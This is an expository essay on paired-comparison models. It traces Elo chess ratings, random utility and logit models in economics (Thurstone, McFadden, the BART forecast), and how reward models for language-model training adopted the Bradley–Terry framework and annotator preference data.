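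Elo's test on the US Open, an annual tournament of twelve rounds, is better because it covers 1,514 participants of all levels. In his results, about 48% of them finished within one point of their expected score and 78% within two. For twelve games between equal players with no draws, the score has a standard deviation of 1.73 points. Under a normal approximation, about 44% of scores would then fall within one point of the expected score and 75% within two, even if every rating were exactly right. Draws make scores less variable, so with perfect ratings these percentages would be somewhat higher. Large errors in the ratings are therefore unlikely.

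Tang and colleagues had far more data, 11.6 million games that 185,000 people played on the website Lichess in 2014. They updated the ratings after every game and used them to forecast the next one. Always predicting 50% gives an average logarithmic loss of 0.693, and Elo's system reduced this to 0.639. The improvement is small partly because many online games are between players of similar strength, and no forecast can do much better than 50% on those. Two newer systems, Glicko and TrueSkill, did slightly better, with losses of 0.635 and 0.631. Both also rank players by a single number, but they keep track of how uncertain it is.

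The same researchers tested whether the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player one fixed score, is exactly true. They split the games at random into two halves and fitted scores to each. If the model were true, the scores from the first half would add only noise to a model already fitted to the second. They added information, so the researchers rejected the model for chess and for all seven of their other datasets, which included tennis, Go and Scrabble.

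This is compatible with the good forecasts because a statistical test on millions of games can detect departures from the model that are too small to matter much in practice. Players also improve and decline, which a fixed score can't capture but Elo's updates can partly follow. Tang and colleagues add that most players have played too few games to reliably estimate the extra parameters of a more complicated model.

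### Ratings drift and belong to a pool

Only differences between ratings affect the forecasts. Elo says he kept 2000 as his reference point because chess players were used to it. The ratings are not tied to any standard outside the pool of players.

If everyone has the same *K*, the winner gains as many points as the loser loses, so games never change the total number of points. Suppose a junior in a pool of 100 players starts at 1200, improves, and reaches 1800. The other 99 have lost 600 points between them, or about 6 each, without playing any worse. If the junior then retires, those points leave the pool for good. This effect, called rating deflation, has been a practical problem. In 2023 the statistician Jeff Sonas reported that lower-rated players were scoring better against higher-rated opponents than FIDE's ratings predicted. FIDE responded in March 2024 by raising ratings below 2000.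 A rating of 1500, for example, became 1700.

At the top of the list, people have worried about inflation instead. Karpov was the only active player rated above 2700 around 1979, but there were 44 in September 2012. Either the best players had become stronger or a rating of 2700 had become easier to get. Results within the pool can't settle which, because they show only how the players did against one another.

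Ratings from different eras are even harder to compare. ChessBase reproduces Elo's list of players' best five-year averages, in which Paul Morphy, born in 1837, and Alexander Alekhine, born in 1892, both have 2690. They never played each other, so their ratings can be compared only through a chain of players whose careers overlapped, and those players got stronger or weaker along the way. In *Chess Ratings*, the chess historian Edward Winter quotes a reader who refused to believe Alekhine's modest position on the list and preferred to judge the quality of the games, while admitting that this was subjective.

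Computers have since made that kind of judgment much less subjective. A strong chess program can estimate how much worse each move was than the best one available, which gives chess an external criterion, the quality of a player's moves regardless of the game's result. *Understanding distributions of chess performances* reports that the relation between skill estimated this way and Elo ratings has been nearly constant since the 1970s. This suggests that most of the new players above 2700 really are that strong. Some agreement is built in because the skill estimates are calibrated to Elo ratings, but a steady drift over the decades would still show. The evidence is mainly about strong players and doesn't rule out deflation at lower ratings. The same method can also compare a national federation's ratings with FIDE's when few people play in both pools.

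### Transitive games that are not additive

A single rating per player cannot represent cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors, which also occur in some real games. In the card game Hearthstone, a type of deck built to beat another may have little chance against a third. Tang and colleagues compared Elo ratings with a system that can represent cycles because it gives each competitor several numbers. For 27 types of Hearthstone deck, the second system reduced the loss from 0.690 to 0.685. For chess, the two systems had nearly the same loss, at 0.6387 and 0.6391. Cycles can also arise for other reasons among choosers with different tastes.

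A game can have no cycles and still not fit Elo's formula. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, distinguish transitive games from additive ones. A game is transitive if, whenever X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, X also usually beats Z. It is additive, as Elo's formula requires, if the log-odds of X beating Z equal the log-odds of X beating Y plus the log-odds of Y beating Z.

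Their example has three players. Here it is with specific numbers, for 100 games between each pair:

| Pair | Wins for the first player | Wins the fitted ratings imply |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 55 | 39 |
| X against Z | 55 | 71 |
| Y against Z | 95 | 79 |

X beats both Y and Z more often than not, and Y usually beats Z, so the results are transitive. If they were also additive, X would beat Z in about 96 games out of 100, but X wins only 55. Perhaps X plays so wildly that every game X plays is close to a coin toss.

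X has won 110 games in all and Y has won 140. By Zermelo's theorem, the fitted ratings must rank the players in the order of these totals, and they put Y about 77 points above X. That gap implies that X will win 39% of games against Y, but X actually wins 55%.

The order of the ratings also depends on the schedule. If X and Y played each other 400 times instead of 100, with the same winning percentages, their fitted ratings would be equal. With more games than that, X would be rated higher. In an additive game, the schedule would affect only the precision of the ratings. Tang and colleagues show that an uneven schedule can put players in the wrong order even when each stronger player does at least as well as every weaker one against all opponents.

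Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player a second number, which they call consistency. The log-odds that one player beats another are the difference in their strengths multiplied by both players' consistencies. A player with low consistency has close games against everyone, as X does. The formula can reproduce all three rows of the table.

They first tested this on 4.7 million Lichess games between highly rated players. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, the fitted model was fully transitive. The model fitted to professional matches in the strategy game StarCraft II was less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games. They then tested prediction on tables of win rates for a range of games, many of them played by computer programs, by hiding a fifth of the entries and predicting them from the rest. Their method had a lower average error than Elo's,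 with the largest gains in games known for cycles, such as simplified poker.

Tang and colleagues tested human chess games from Lichess and found that using more than one number per player made almost no difference to prediction. The case against additivity is therefore weaker for human chess than the paper's title suggests. A single rating per player seems to lose little predictive accuracy in chess, though it would lose more in Hearthstone.

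### What sort of property a rating is

A rating describes a player's tendency to win under certain rules against the members of a certain pool. This tendency is a disposition, like the fragility of glass. A glass is fragile even while it sits safely on a shelf, and a player rated 1600 has a 76% expected score against one rated 1400 even if they never meet.

Elo pointed out that mass is also measured by comparison, and he thought chess ratings belonged to the same general theory of measurement. But physicists could compare other masses with a standard kilogram kept near Paris, while chess has no standard player whose strength stays the same from one decade to the next. The ratio of two masses also doesn't depend on which other objects are compared, whereas the order of X and Y depended on how often each of them played Z. This dependence is slight when a game is close to additive, and a difference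 in ratings can then be treated as if it depended only on the two players.

Chess strength is a matter of fact, even though it is relative to a pool of players. For example, if a junior has improved since her last tournament, her federation's rating for her is too low, and she can prove this by winning more often than it predicts.

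## Random utility in economics and marketing

Economists use nearly the same equation to explain which products people buy and how they travel to work. They call the latent score "utility" and assume that each person chooses the option with the highest utility. The rules of chess determine who won a game, but a product wins a comparison only because somebody chose it, so most economists have taken for granted that the score measures taste.

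The Bradley–Terry model also probably owes more to food testing than to games, since statisticians generally describe the data in Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper as coming from taste tests. This doesn't mean the model's scores must measure preference. A food company can ask tasters which sample they enjoy more, but it can also use them to detect salt, which a laboratory can measure too.

### Thurstone's hats, shoes and overcoats

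By 1930 economists were describing consumers' wants with indifference curves. Each curve joins combinations of goods that a person likes equally, such as 8 hats with 8 pairs of shoes and 4 hats with 16 pairs. Apparently nobody had tried to trace one by experiment until the economist Henry Schultz suggested it to Thurstone, his colleague at Chicago. Thurstone recalled that they understood each other better once they pictured a solid model whose base measured the amounts of two goods and whose height measured utility. Horizontal slices of the model give indifference curves. In a vertical slice only one good varies, and utility should rise with the logarithm of its quantity, as in Fechner's law.

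*Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (Moscati, 2004) describes how Thurstone then asked a woman to compare a starting combination, such as 8 hats and 8 pairs of shoes, with others, more than 200 in all. He plotted her answers and drew the curve that best separated the combinations she preferred from those she rejected, discounting a few anomalous answers. The curves fitted a rule in which the satisfaction from each good is a constant times the logarithm of its quantity. Thurstone estimated the constants from her choices between hats and shoes and between hats and overcoats, then used them to predict her choices between shoes and overcoats. He found the agreement satisfactory. This was a fair test of the rule because he had not used the third set of choices to estimate the constants, but it involved only one person choosing among imaginary clothes.

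Economists were unimpressed when Thurstone presented the experiment to the Econometric Society in 1932. The statistician Mordecai Ezekiel objected that people's answers to questions can differ from what they do, and another participant questioned whether satisfaction could be measured at all. Thurstone assumed that satisfaction is a measurable quantity, whereas many economists were coming to believe that utility only ranks options, so any numbers that put the options in the right order work equally well.

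In 1942 W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman argued that even an experiment with real goods would probably fail. They imagined giving a child different combinations of candy and ice cream to eat. The experimenter would need to repeat each offer over many days, and the child's preferences would change before there was enough data to draw a curve. This is a problem for any method that treats repeated choices as measurements of one fixed quantity, because tastes, unlike the weight of a cylinder, can change between trials.

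### How utility became random

In 1936 Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen dismissed Thurstone's experiment in a footnote as irrelevant to a theory of actual choice. *Probabilising the consumer* (Lenfant, 2018) explains that he nevertheless introduced a probabilistic model in the same article. He supposed that a consumer who often faces the same two options may hesitate, and defined the probability that the consumer would judge one greater than the other. He borrowed the idea from psychologists' work on the smallest differences people can perceive, and thought the ordinary theory would hold if consumers had long enough to decide. Economists almost entirely ignored the model until the 1950s.

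By the end of the 1950s, there were two ways to model choice as probabilistic. Under Luce's 1959 axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever other options are available. In Thurstone's model, each choice results from reactions that vary randomly. Jacob Marschak brought Thurstone's model into economics in 1960 by interpreting the reactions as levels of satisfaction, and called the result random utility maximization. He also proved that, for any finite set of options, choices that obey Luce's axiom could result from people maximizing utilities that have a random part.

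Random choice also gives utility a scale. If a person always chooses A over B, we know only that A's utility is higher, but if they choose A 73% of the time, we can estimate the difference in utility in units of the noise. According to Lenfant, Marschak wanted to find out whether probabilistic choice could be used to measure utility beyond a ranking.

Random utility theory also rules out some patterns of choice. In work published in 1960, H. D. Block and Marschak studied which patterns it allows. Adding an option, for example, can never increase the share of people who choose an existing one. If a restaurant adds fish to its menu and the share of customers ordering steak rises, utilities that stay the same when the menu changes can't explain the increase.

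Daniel McFadden, who later won a Nobel prize for this work, turned the theory into a practical tool. In *Decisiones económicas* (2001), he recalls that Phoebe Cottingham, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked him in 1965 for help with her thesis on how California's highway department chose freeway routes. He proposed a version of Luce's model in which each route's score was a sum of its features, such as construction cost, length and the parkland it would take, weighted by the department's tastes. Cottingham finished her thesis before his computer program worked, but he later used it to analyze her data.

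The weighted sum made the model much more useful because McFadden could use it to score a route that nobody had considered, as long as he knew the route's features. A chess federation, by contrast, needs results from a new player before it can rate them.

### Deriving the logit formula

McFadden called his version conditional logit. Suppose a commuter can drive, take the bus or take the train. The utility of each option *i* has two parts:

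$$U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i$$

*V* is the part the analyst can calculate from known facts about the option and the commuter, such as travel time, cost and income. The noise, ε, is everything else that affects the choice. The commuter picks the option with the highest total, *U*. To get choice probabilities, the analyst assumes the noise for each option is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below *x* is exp(−*e*⁻ˣ).

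Now suppose that option *i* has a total utility of *u*. It wins if every other option has a total below *u*, and for option *j* the probability of this is

$$P(U_j < u) = \exp(-e^{V_j}e^{-u})$$

Because the draws are independent, the analyst can multiply these probabilities together for all the other options. Multiplying by the probability density of option *i* at *u* and adding up over every possible value of *u* gives

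$$P(i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{V_i}e^{-u}\exp\Big(-e^{-u}\sum_j e^{V_j}\Big)\,du$$

The sum now includes option *i*, because its own density supplies the missing term. Substituting *t* for *e*⁻ᵘ leaves a simple integral:

$$P(i) = e^{V_i}\int_0^\infty \exp\Big(-t\sum_j e^{V_j}\Big)\,dt = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model with *V* as the latent score *s*. If driving scores 1 and the bus and train both score 0, their exponentials are 2.72, 1 and 1, so 58% of such commuters should drive, 21% should take the bus and 21% should take the train.

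McFadden proved that if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, only the Gumbel distribution leads to Luce's formula. Normal noise gives Thurstone's model, which economists call probit. Its choice probabilities have no simple formula for three or more options, which was a serious drawback when computing was expensive.

### What the noise stands for

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), psychologists regarded a person's choice as inherently random, but McFadden treated it as fully determined. The randomness in his model comes from what the analyst doesn't know. In 1977 the economist Charles Manski distinguished four sources of this randomness, any of which could explain why a commuter takes the bus when driving has the higher score in the model.

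The first is an unobserved attribute of the options. Perhaps this bus has comfortable seats and the survey didn't ask about them. The second is a difference between people. She may hate driving much more than others of her age and income. The third is measurement error. The survey may have recorded a ten-minute walk to the bus stop that really takes three minutes. Finally, the formula for *V* may have the wrong form. It might count every extra minute of travel equally when she cares only about reaching work by nine.

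The commuter made no mistake in any of these cases. A person who calls the lighter of two weights heavier has made a mistake, and the experimenter can reduce such errors by letting the person lift the weights again or more carefully. A better survey reduces the economist's noise, even if the commuter makes exactly the same choices as before.

An observer's errors in comparing weights tend to cancel out over many lifts, but if the commuter takes the bus because she hates driving, she will take it again tomorrow, and her dislike will not average out over a hundred days. An analyst who treats those hundred choices as independent draws will be much too confident about what commuters in general want.

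Consumers do make mistakes of another kind, such as misjudging costs. In an article for Access Magazine, McFadden writes that people respond more strongly to direct costs, such as parking charges, than to indirect ones, such as the loss in a car's value. A driver who has never thought about depreciation may be wrong about how much it costs to drive to work. On the taste reading, her dislike of buses can't be a mistake, though her estimate of the cost of driving still can. Her choice depends on both, and a fitted utility combines them.

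Economists have long known about this and usually set it aside. McFadden (2013), in *The New Science of Pleasure*, quotes Frank Taussig, who conceded in 1912 that people often buy things that harm them but concluded that "we must accept the consumer as the final judge". This rule is reasonable for forecasting sales but harder to defend for finding out what would make people better off.

Taste may also depend on how someone asks about it. McFadden gave a voucher for a pencil to each of 172 students, chosen at random from an economics class of 345, and held an auction in which the students could trade. Because the allocation was random, he expected about 86 vouchers to change hands, but only 32 did. The median buyer offered 10 cents, while the median seller wanted a dollar. Being given a voucher seems to have changed what a pencil was worth to the students or made them reluctant to trade. Either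 way, the auction didn't reveal a single value that each student had placed on a pencil beforehand.

### The red bus and the blue bus

Logit has a well-known weakness when some options are close substitutes. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company then repaints half its buses red and changes nothing else. No driver has a reason to stop driving, so we would expect half the commuters to still drive, a quarter to take a red bus and a quarter a blue one.

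Logit predicts that the car, the blue bus and the red bus will each get one third of travelers. The car and the blue bus were equally popular before the red bus was added, so they have equal scores, and the formula keeps the odds between them at one to one whatever else is available. The red bus has the same score as the blue one because they differ only in color. Adding it therefore lowers the predicted share of drivers from 50% to 33%.

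This error comes from a property that Luce's axiom requires, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits the economist Gérard Debreu with first pointing out the problem, in 1960.

The problem arises from treating each option's noise as an independent draw. Someone who takes the blue bus because parking is expensive has the same reason to take the red one. But the derivation gives the red bus its own independent draw, so commuters get an extra chance to find a bus they like.

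Paired comparisons would not reveal this. If researchers offered the same commuters two options at a time, the commuters would split evenly between the car and either bus, and would presumably choose between the two bus colors at random. The Bradley–Terry model fits all three pairs perfectly with equal scores. The error appears only when someone uses those scores to predict a choice among all three options.

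When the property does hold, an analyst can estimate the utilities of two options using only the people who chose one of them. Jerry Hausman and McFadden published a test based on this in 1984. The analyst fits the model to all the options and then to a subset. If the odds don't depend on the menu, the two sets of estimates should differ only by chance.

Nested logit repairs the bus example by grouping similar options. A commuter chooses between driving and taking a bus, and a bus rider chooses a color. The model has an extra parameter, λ, which is 1 if the noise for the two buses is independent and approaches 0 as the buses become perfect substitutes. When all three scores are equal, the share of commuters who take a bus is

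$$P(\text{bus}) = \frac{2^\lambda}{1 + 2^\lambda}$$

If λ is 1, two thirds of the commuters take a bus, as in ordinary logit. If λ is 0.5, 59% do. As λ approaches 0, the share approaches one half, or a quarter for each color of bus.

The analyst can estimate λ from choices among all three options but has to decide which options belong together. This is easy with two identical buses but harder with a shared taxi, which is like a car in some ways and a bus in others.

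### A cycle among consistent people

Bradley–Terry can also fail to fit the pairwise choices themselves. Suppose 300 people are split into three equal groups. From best to worst, the first group ranks the options A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Everyone always votes according to their own ranking.

| Pair | First group (A, B, C) | Second group (B, C, A) | Third group (C, A, B) | Total | Bradley–Terry prediction |
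|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A | 200 to 100 for A | 150 to 150 |
| B against C | B | B | C | 200 to 100 for B | 150 to 150 |
| C against A | A | C | C | 200 to 100 for C | 150 to 150 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 200 to 100. Every option has 300 wins and 300 losses, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that people don't care which option they get, even though everyone has a favorite and a least favorite.

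The equal scores do correctly predict how people choose from all three options at once, because each option is the favorite of 100 people. In the bus example, the scores correctly predicted choices between pairs but not choices from the full set.

The cycles here come from adding up the votes of people who disagree, as in the paradox of majority voting, whereas those in Hearthstone come from the way decks counter one another. But a cycle in pooled data doesn't prove that people disagree, since one person can produce the same pattern. Moscati describes an experiment from the early 1950s in which the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The first partner was the most intelligent but the least good-looking, the second was the best-looking but the poorest, and the third was the richest but the least intelligent. Ranking the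 partners by intelligence, looks and wealth gives the same three rankings as the groups in the table.

Seventeen students chose in a cycle, and May thought they did so because they picked whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria. Researchers need each person's answers to all three pairs to tell whether a cycle comes from disagreement between people or from individuals like these.

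The totals alone can still rule out some explanations. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A", so in any mixture of such rankings, the shares of people who agree with each statement add up to at most 2. In the table they add up to exactly 2. If 73% had agreed with each statement, the sum would be 2.19, and neither differences between people nor one person's changing moods could explain it. McFadden and the economist Marcel Richter generalized this limit into a condition that choice data must satisfy to be compatible with random utility.

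### Mixed logit and ideal points

Mixed logit can reproduce the cycle by giving different people different scores. Suppose the first group's scores for A, B and C are 6, 3 and 0, and each of the other groups assigns the same three scores according to its own ranking. Within each group, choices follow ordinary logit. The first and third groups choose A over B 95% of the time and the second almost never does, so A wins 64% of the comparisons overall. The winning share is also 64% in the other two pairs, and it approaches two thirds as the gaps between the scores widen.

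Analysts rarely know the groups in advance. They usually assume that the weights people put on cost, time and other features follow a distribution, such as a normal curve, and estimate its average and spread. Mixed logit also avoids the red bus problem, because an average of logit probabilities is not generally a logit probability. If half the commuters strongly prefer any bus to a car and the other half strongly prefer the car, repainting some of the buses hardly changes the number of drivers.

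To forecast sales, a company needs to know how tastes vary across its customers, but not which customer has which tastes. Estimating that variation still usually requires repeated choices by the same people, to tell lasting differences in taste from wavering, and their tastes have to stay fairly stable between choices.

McFadden and the economist Kenneth Train proved that mixed logit can approximate any well-behaved random utility model as closely as desired. This flexibility makes it useful for prediction, but it also makes a good fit weak evidence for the distribution of tastes the analyst assumed.

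Ideal-point models describe differences in taste in another way. Each person has a most preferred position, and an option's utility falls with its distance from that position. Given coffees with zero, two and four spoonfuls of sugar, someone whose ideal is two will rank the middle cup first, while another person may want no sugar. More sugar is better only up to a point that differs between drinkers, so no single weight on sugar can describe them all.

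If the options lie on a single line, ideal points can't produce the cycle in the table. Nobody can like the middle option least, because one of the others is always farther from their ideal, but in the table each option is some group's least favorite. With two dimensions, such as sweetness and strength, the cycle becomes possible. We can put A, B and C at the corners of an equilateral triangle and place the first group's ideal on the side between A and B, closer to A. That group then prefers A to B and B to C. The other two groups' ideals go in the corresponding places on the other sides.

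### Prices and the option to buy nothing

Market researchers use these models in conjoint analysis, which estimates how much people value each feature of a product from their choices among whole products. Respondents might see several coffee machines with different prices and features and say which they would buy. According to McFadden, Thurstone's study of hats and shoes was the first conjoint experiment on consumer demand, but economists took no part when marketers first adopted the method.

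Suppose the fitted utility of a basic coffee machine is 3 minus 0.05 for every dollar of its price, and a built-in grinder adds 1. The grinder is then worth 1/0.05, or $20, because a price increase of that size would cancel its benefit. Economists call this the willingness to pay.

Willingness to pay avoids the problem of the arbitrary unit. If a second group of respondents had the same tastes but answered half as consistently, both weights would be half as large, and the grinder would still be worth $20. But willingness to pay doesn't measure liking alone, because richer people usually mind a given price less and may offer more for a grinder even if they don't want it more than others do.

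The arbitrary zero matters when a company wants to know how much it will sell. Suppose the basic machine costs $60 and the one with a grinder costs $80. By the formula, both have a utility of 0. If the researchers also offer the option to buy nothing and set its utility to 0, logit predicts that a third of people will choose each machine and a third will buy neither. If the company then raises both prices by $20, both machines' utilities fall to −1. The predicted share for each machine drops to 21%, and the predicted share who buy nothing rises to 58%.

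If respondents had had to choose one of the machines, the same model would have predicted an even split at either pair of prices, so the company could have doubled its prices without appearing to lose customers. Paired comparisons of products can show which machine people prefer but not whether they would buy either.

Comparing combinations of goods is another way to find a zero. If the utilities of two goods add up when a person gets both, then whether the person prefers A and B together to C depends on where the zero is, because adding 10 to every score adds 20 to the utility of the pair but only 10 to that of C. In the 1950s, Thurstone reported that his laboratory at Chapel Hill had found such a zero by experiment and shown that subjective values were additive. But utilities don't always add up, since a second coffee machine is worth much less than the first to most people.

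Ezekiel's complaint about hypothetical choices still applies to conjoint analysis. McFadden concludes that conjoint analysis works best when people choose among a few realistic, familiar and fully described products, ideally with some chance that they will have to buy what they choose. The method has predicted preferences for car features quite accurately. Its results are less reliable when people rate products on a scale, state a price that would make them indifferent, or judge unfamiliar products.

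### The BART forecast

McFadden's best-known test of random utility used real trips from before and after the opening of Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), San Francisco's new rail system, in the early 1970s. His team surveyed commuters before it opened, fitted a logit model to how they traveled to work, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running. Because BART's score depended on features such as travel time and cost, the model could predict its share of trips before anyone had chosen it.

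McFadden gives the results for 631 people:

| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Standard error (percentage points) | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 11.4 | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 22.9% | 10.7 | 21.7% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 3.7 | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% | 2.5 | 6.2% |

The official forecast in 1973 was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. It was loosely based on a gravity model, which predicts the number of trips between two areas from their sizes and the travel time between them, without representing individual travelers.

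McFadden acknowledged that the near-perfect prediction for BART involved some luck. The forecast had a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so an actual share of 4% or 9% would also have been compatible with it. The predictions in the table use the travel options that each person actually had after BART opened, so they test the choice model and not the team's ability to foresee how the trains would run.

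The model's predictions did contain some information about individuals. On average, it gave the 39 people who later rode BART a 29% chance of doing so, and everyone else about 5%. A model using only the overall shares would have given everyone 6%.

In Access Magazine, McFadden wrote that the team had been "right for the wrong reasons" to some extent. They had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how many would still take the bus. We would expect the second error from the red bus problem, because a new train should take proportionally more passengers from buses than from cars. But the prediction for buses was only 2.7 points too high, less than one standard error, so the error could be due to chance.

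McFadden's team had not used the trips people made in 1975 to estimate the scores, so those trips are an external criterion for the model. They can be used to check whether the scores predict choices, but not whether the people who drove were right to drive. Predicting choices is the test that matters to an economist who defines utility by what people choose.

Thurstone denied that agreement with behavior validates an attitude scale. In *The Measurement of Value*, he discussed a study by Samuel Stouffer, who had found fairly good agreement between what people said about the prohibition of alcohol and how they behaved. Thurstone thought this interesting, but argued that a man may speak and act consistently while privately feeling something else. Similarly, someone who dislikes trains may ride BART every day because parking downtown is too expensive. A model that gives BART a high score for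 that person predicts the choice correctly but does not measure how much the person likes trains.

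## What reward modeling took from each tradition

Reward modeling came to language models from research on simulated robots and video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) aimed to train software for tasks where nobody could write a formula for success, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned to predict a reward from their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then changed the software's behavior to increase that reward.

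"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", by researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, links its equation to all three traditions in one short passage. It says that the equation follows the Bradley–Terry model and is a special case of the "Luce–Shepard choice rule", and that the rewards are analogous to Elo's chess ratings. It then adds that people make errors at a constant rate.

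### Three citations and an error rate

By using the Bradley–Terry model, the researchers commit themselves to one score per clip and to log-odds that add up, which rules out cycles.

The Luce–Shepard rule is more general because Luce's part also covers choices from larger sets, but this makes no difference when a person compares only two clips at a time. Shepard's part comes from a 1957 paper by the psychologist Roger Shepard on how people generalize from one stimulus to another, and so confuse them, depending on how far apart the two are in "psychological space". To apply the rule to clips, Christiano and colleagues also assume that a clip's score is the sum of the rewards at each moment, so people don't care when in the clip something good happens. Developers of language models later dropped this assumption and gave each response a single score.

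In chess, the difference between two players' Elo scores estimates the chance that one defeats the other. Reward modeling uses the difference between two clips' scores in a similar way, to estimate the chance that a human chooses one over the other. The clips don't play each other, so the analogy carries over Elo's scale but not the rules that decide who won.

For the error rate, Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however large the difference between the clips:

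$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = 0.9\,\sigma(s_i - s_j) + 0.05$$

Even a clip with a much lower score than its rival now wins 5% of the time. If A beats B 73 times in 100, the gap between their scores is 1.13, compared with 0.99 in the plain model. If B also beats C 73 times in 100, the predicted number of wins for A over C is 86 in 100, compared with 88 in the plain model. It would take thousands of comparisons to distinguish between those two rates.

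The error rate matters more when one clip is obviously better. Suppose the network scores one clip 10 points above another and somebody picks the worse one by accident. In the plain model, the loss on that answer is 10 and keeps growing with the gap, so one slip can distort the scores. Adding the error rate caps the loss at about 3.

Psychologists who study perception use the same correction and call it a lapse rate. It covers slips in reporting a choice, which are possible on either reading. For example, a drinker who prefers the left-hand beer makes an error by absent-mindedly pointing to the other. The lapse rate therefore doesn't favor the strength reading, even though people can only make errors if there is something to get wrong.

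The tasks give the strength reading better support. Most of them had a true reward, such as the score in an Atari game, which the researchers hid from the network. They told contractors to select the clip "in which better things happen" and explained what counted as better. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, moving right mattered most and height broke ties, so a contractor who chose a robot moving left over one moving right had made a mistake.

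The true reward also provided an external criterion. In the robot tasks, the method nearly matched ordinary training on the true reward with 700 comparisons per task. People's answers were usually a little less useful than simulated answers computed from the true reward, except for a robot called Ant, where they were more useful, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

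The backflip had no true reward. The researchers compared the clips themselves and judged the result by watching it. Most requests to a chatbot have no true reward either.

### What developers asked annotators

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the method to train language models to summarize Reddit posts. They defined the task as producing summaries as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired annotators only because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. In an earlier project, annotators had approved of summaries the researchers considered fairly poor.

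To prevent this, the OpenAI team gave new annotators paid practice comparisons and, for some of these, immediately showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later fired the lowest performers. The instructions listed essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style, roughly in order of importance, but gave no fixed rule for trading one against another.

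The researchers measured "labeler accuracy" by how often annotators chose the same summary as the researchers did. The annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. These figures show that the training worked, but because neither compares choices against an independent standard, they don't show that either group could tell which summary was better.

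When the project's researchers discussed comparisons with one another, their agreement rose to about 95%. This doesn't establish that there was a right answer. Someone may have pointed out that a summary misstated the post, but the researchers could also have talked each other into a shared preference.

The majority choice of three annotators also matched the researchers' choice more often than a single annotator's did, 77% of the time instead of 72%. Random errors would explain this, but so would differences in taste. Suppose that everyone, including the researchers, independently picks the truly better summary 83% of the time and that all pairs are equally hard. Two people will then agree 72% of the time, and the majority of three will agree with a researcher 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%. The arithmetic is the same if neither summary is truly better and 83% of people prefer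 the same one, in which case the majority vote removes minority tastes instead of mistakes.

Stiennon and colleagues describe the reward model's output as the log-odds that a summary "is the better one, as judged by our labelers". The phrase "the better one" fits reading the score as a measure of strength, but since the labelers are the judges, the score could also be read as a measure of their taste.

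Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. In one part, candidates ranked responses by overall quality, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own choices. For the training data, the contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, as Hevner had done with handwriting, so nine responses gave 36 pairs. A ranking can't contain a cycle, so this procedure also hides some of the evidence that could have counted against the Bradley–Terry model.

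The instructions for the final evaluation asked for responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful response has to correct the false premise, and an annotator who rewards a response for accepting it has made a mistake. For borderline cases, the instructions told annotators to consider "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" trying to help with the task. Annotators therefore judged clear cases against a standard and used their own preference when the standard didn't decide the matter.

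The standard also changed. Annotators put helpfulness to the user first when producing the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The reward model learned from the earlier priorities, so a response with a high score wouldn't necessarily do well under the later ones.

Instructions can affect scores in less obvious ways. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately. The researchers suspected that such answers came partly from their instruction to reward "epistemic humility", meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. If they were right, the score reflected a rule that annotators had applied too broadly. Calling this the annotators' taste would be misleading, because they might not have liked such an answer without that instruction.

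Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless favor something close to the taste reading. They write that they trained the model on the preferences of a particular group of annotators, and that those preferences depended on the instructions and on being paid for the work. They add that they trained it on their own preferences too, because they wrote the instructions and answered the annotators' questions.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave annotators more freedom, mostly letting them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. In one task, annotators asked for help with something and chose the "more helpful and honest (i.e. better)" response. In another, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behavior and chose the more harmful response. The researchers called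 the network trained on these choices a preference model, although they had asked which response was better.

Preference models trained mainly on one of these datasets did much worse than chance on the other. A refusal is often the best response to a harmful request and the worst response to a harmless one, so the two sets of comparisons can't both be noisy measurements of a single property. A preference model trained on both datasets could handle both kinds of request. The strength interpretation can be consistent with this result if quality means suitability for a particular request, but someone still has to decide what suits each one.

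Bai and colleagues also used Elo scores to compare whole language models. Annotators preferred the best model's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, or a lead of 49 Elo points. The researchers caution that this doesn't necessarily reflect performance on real tasks.

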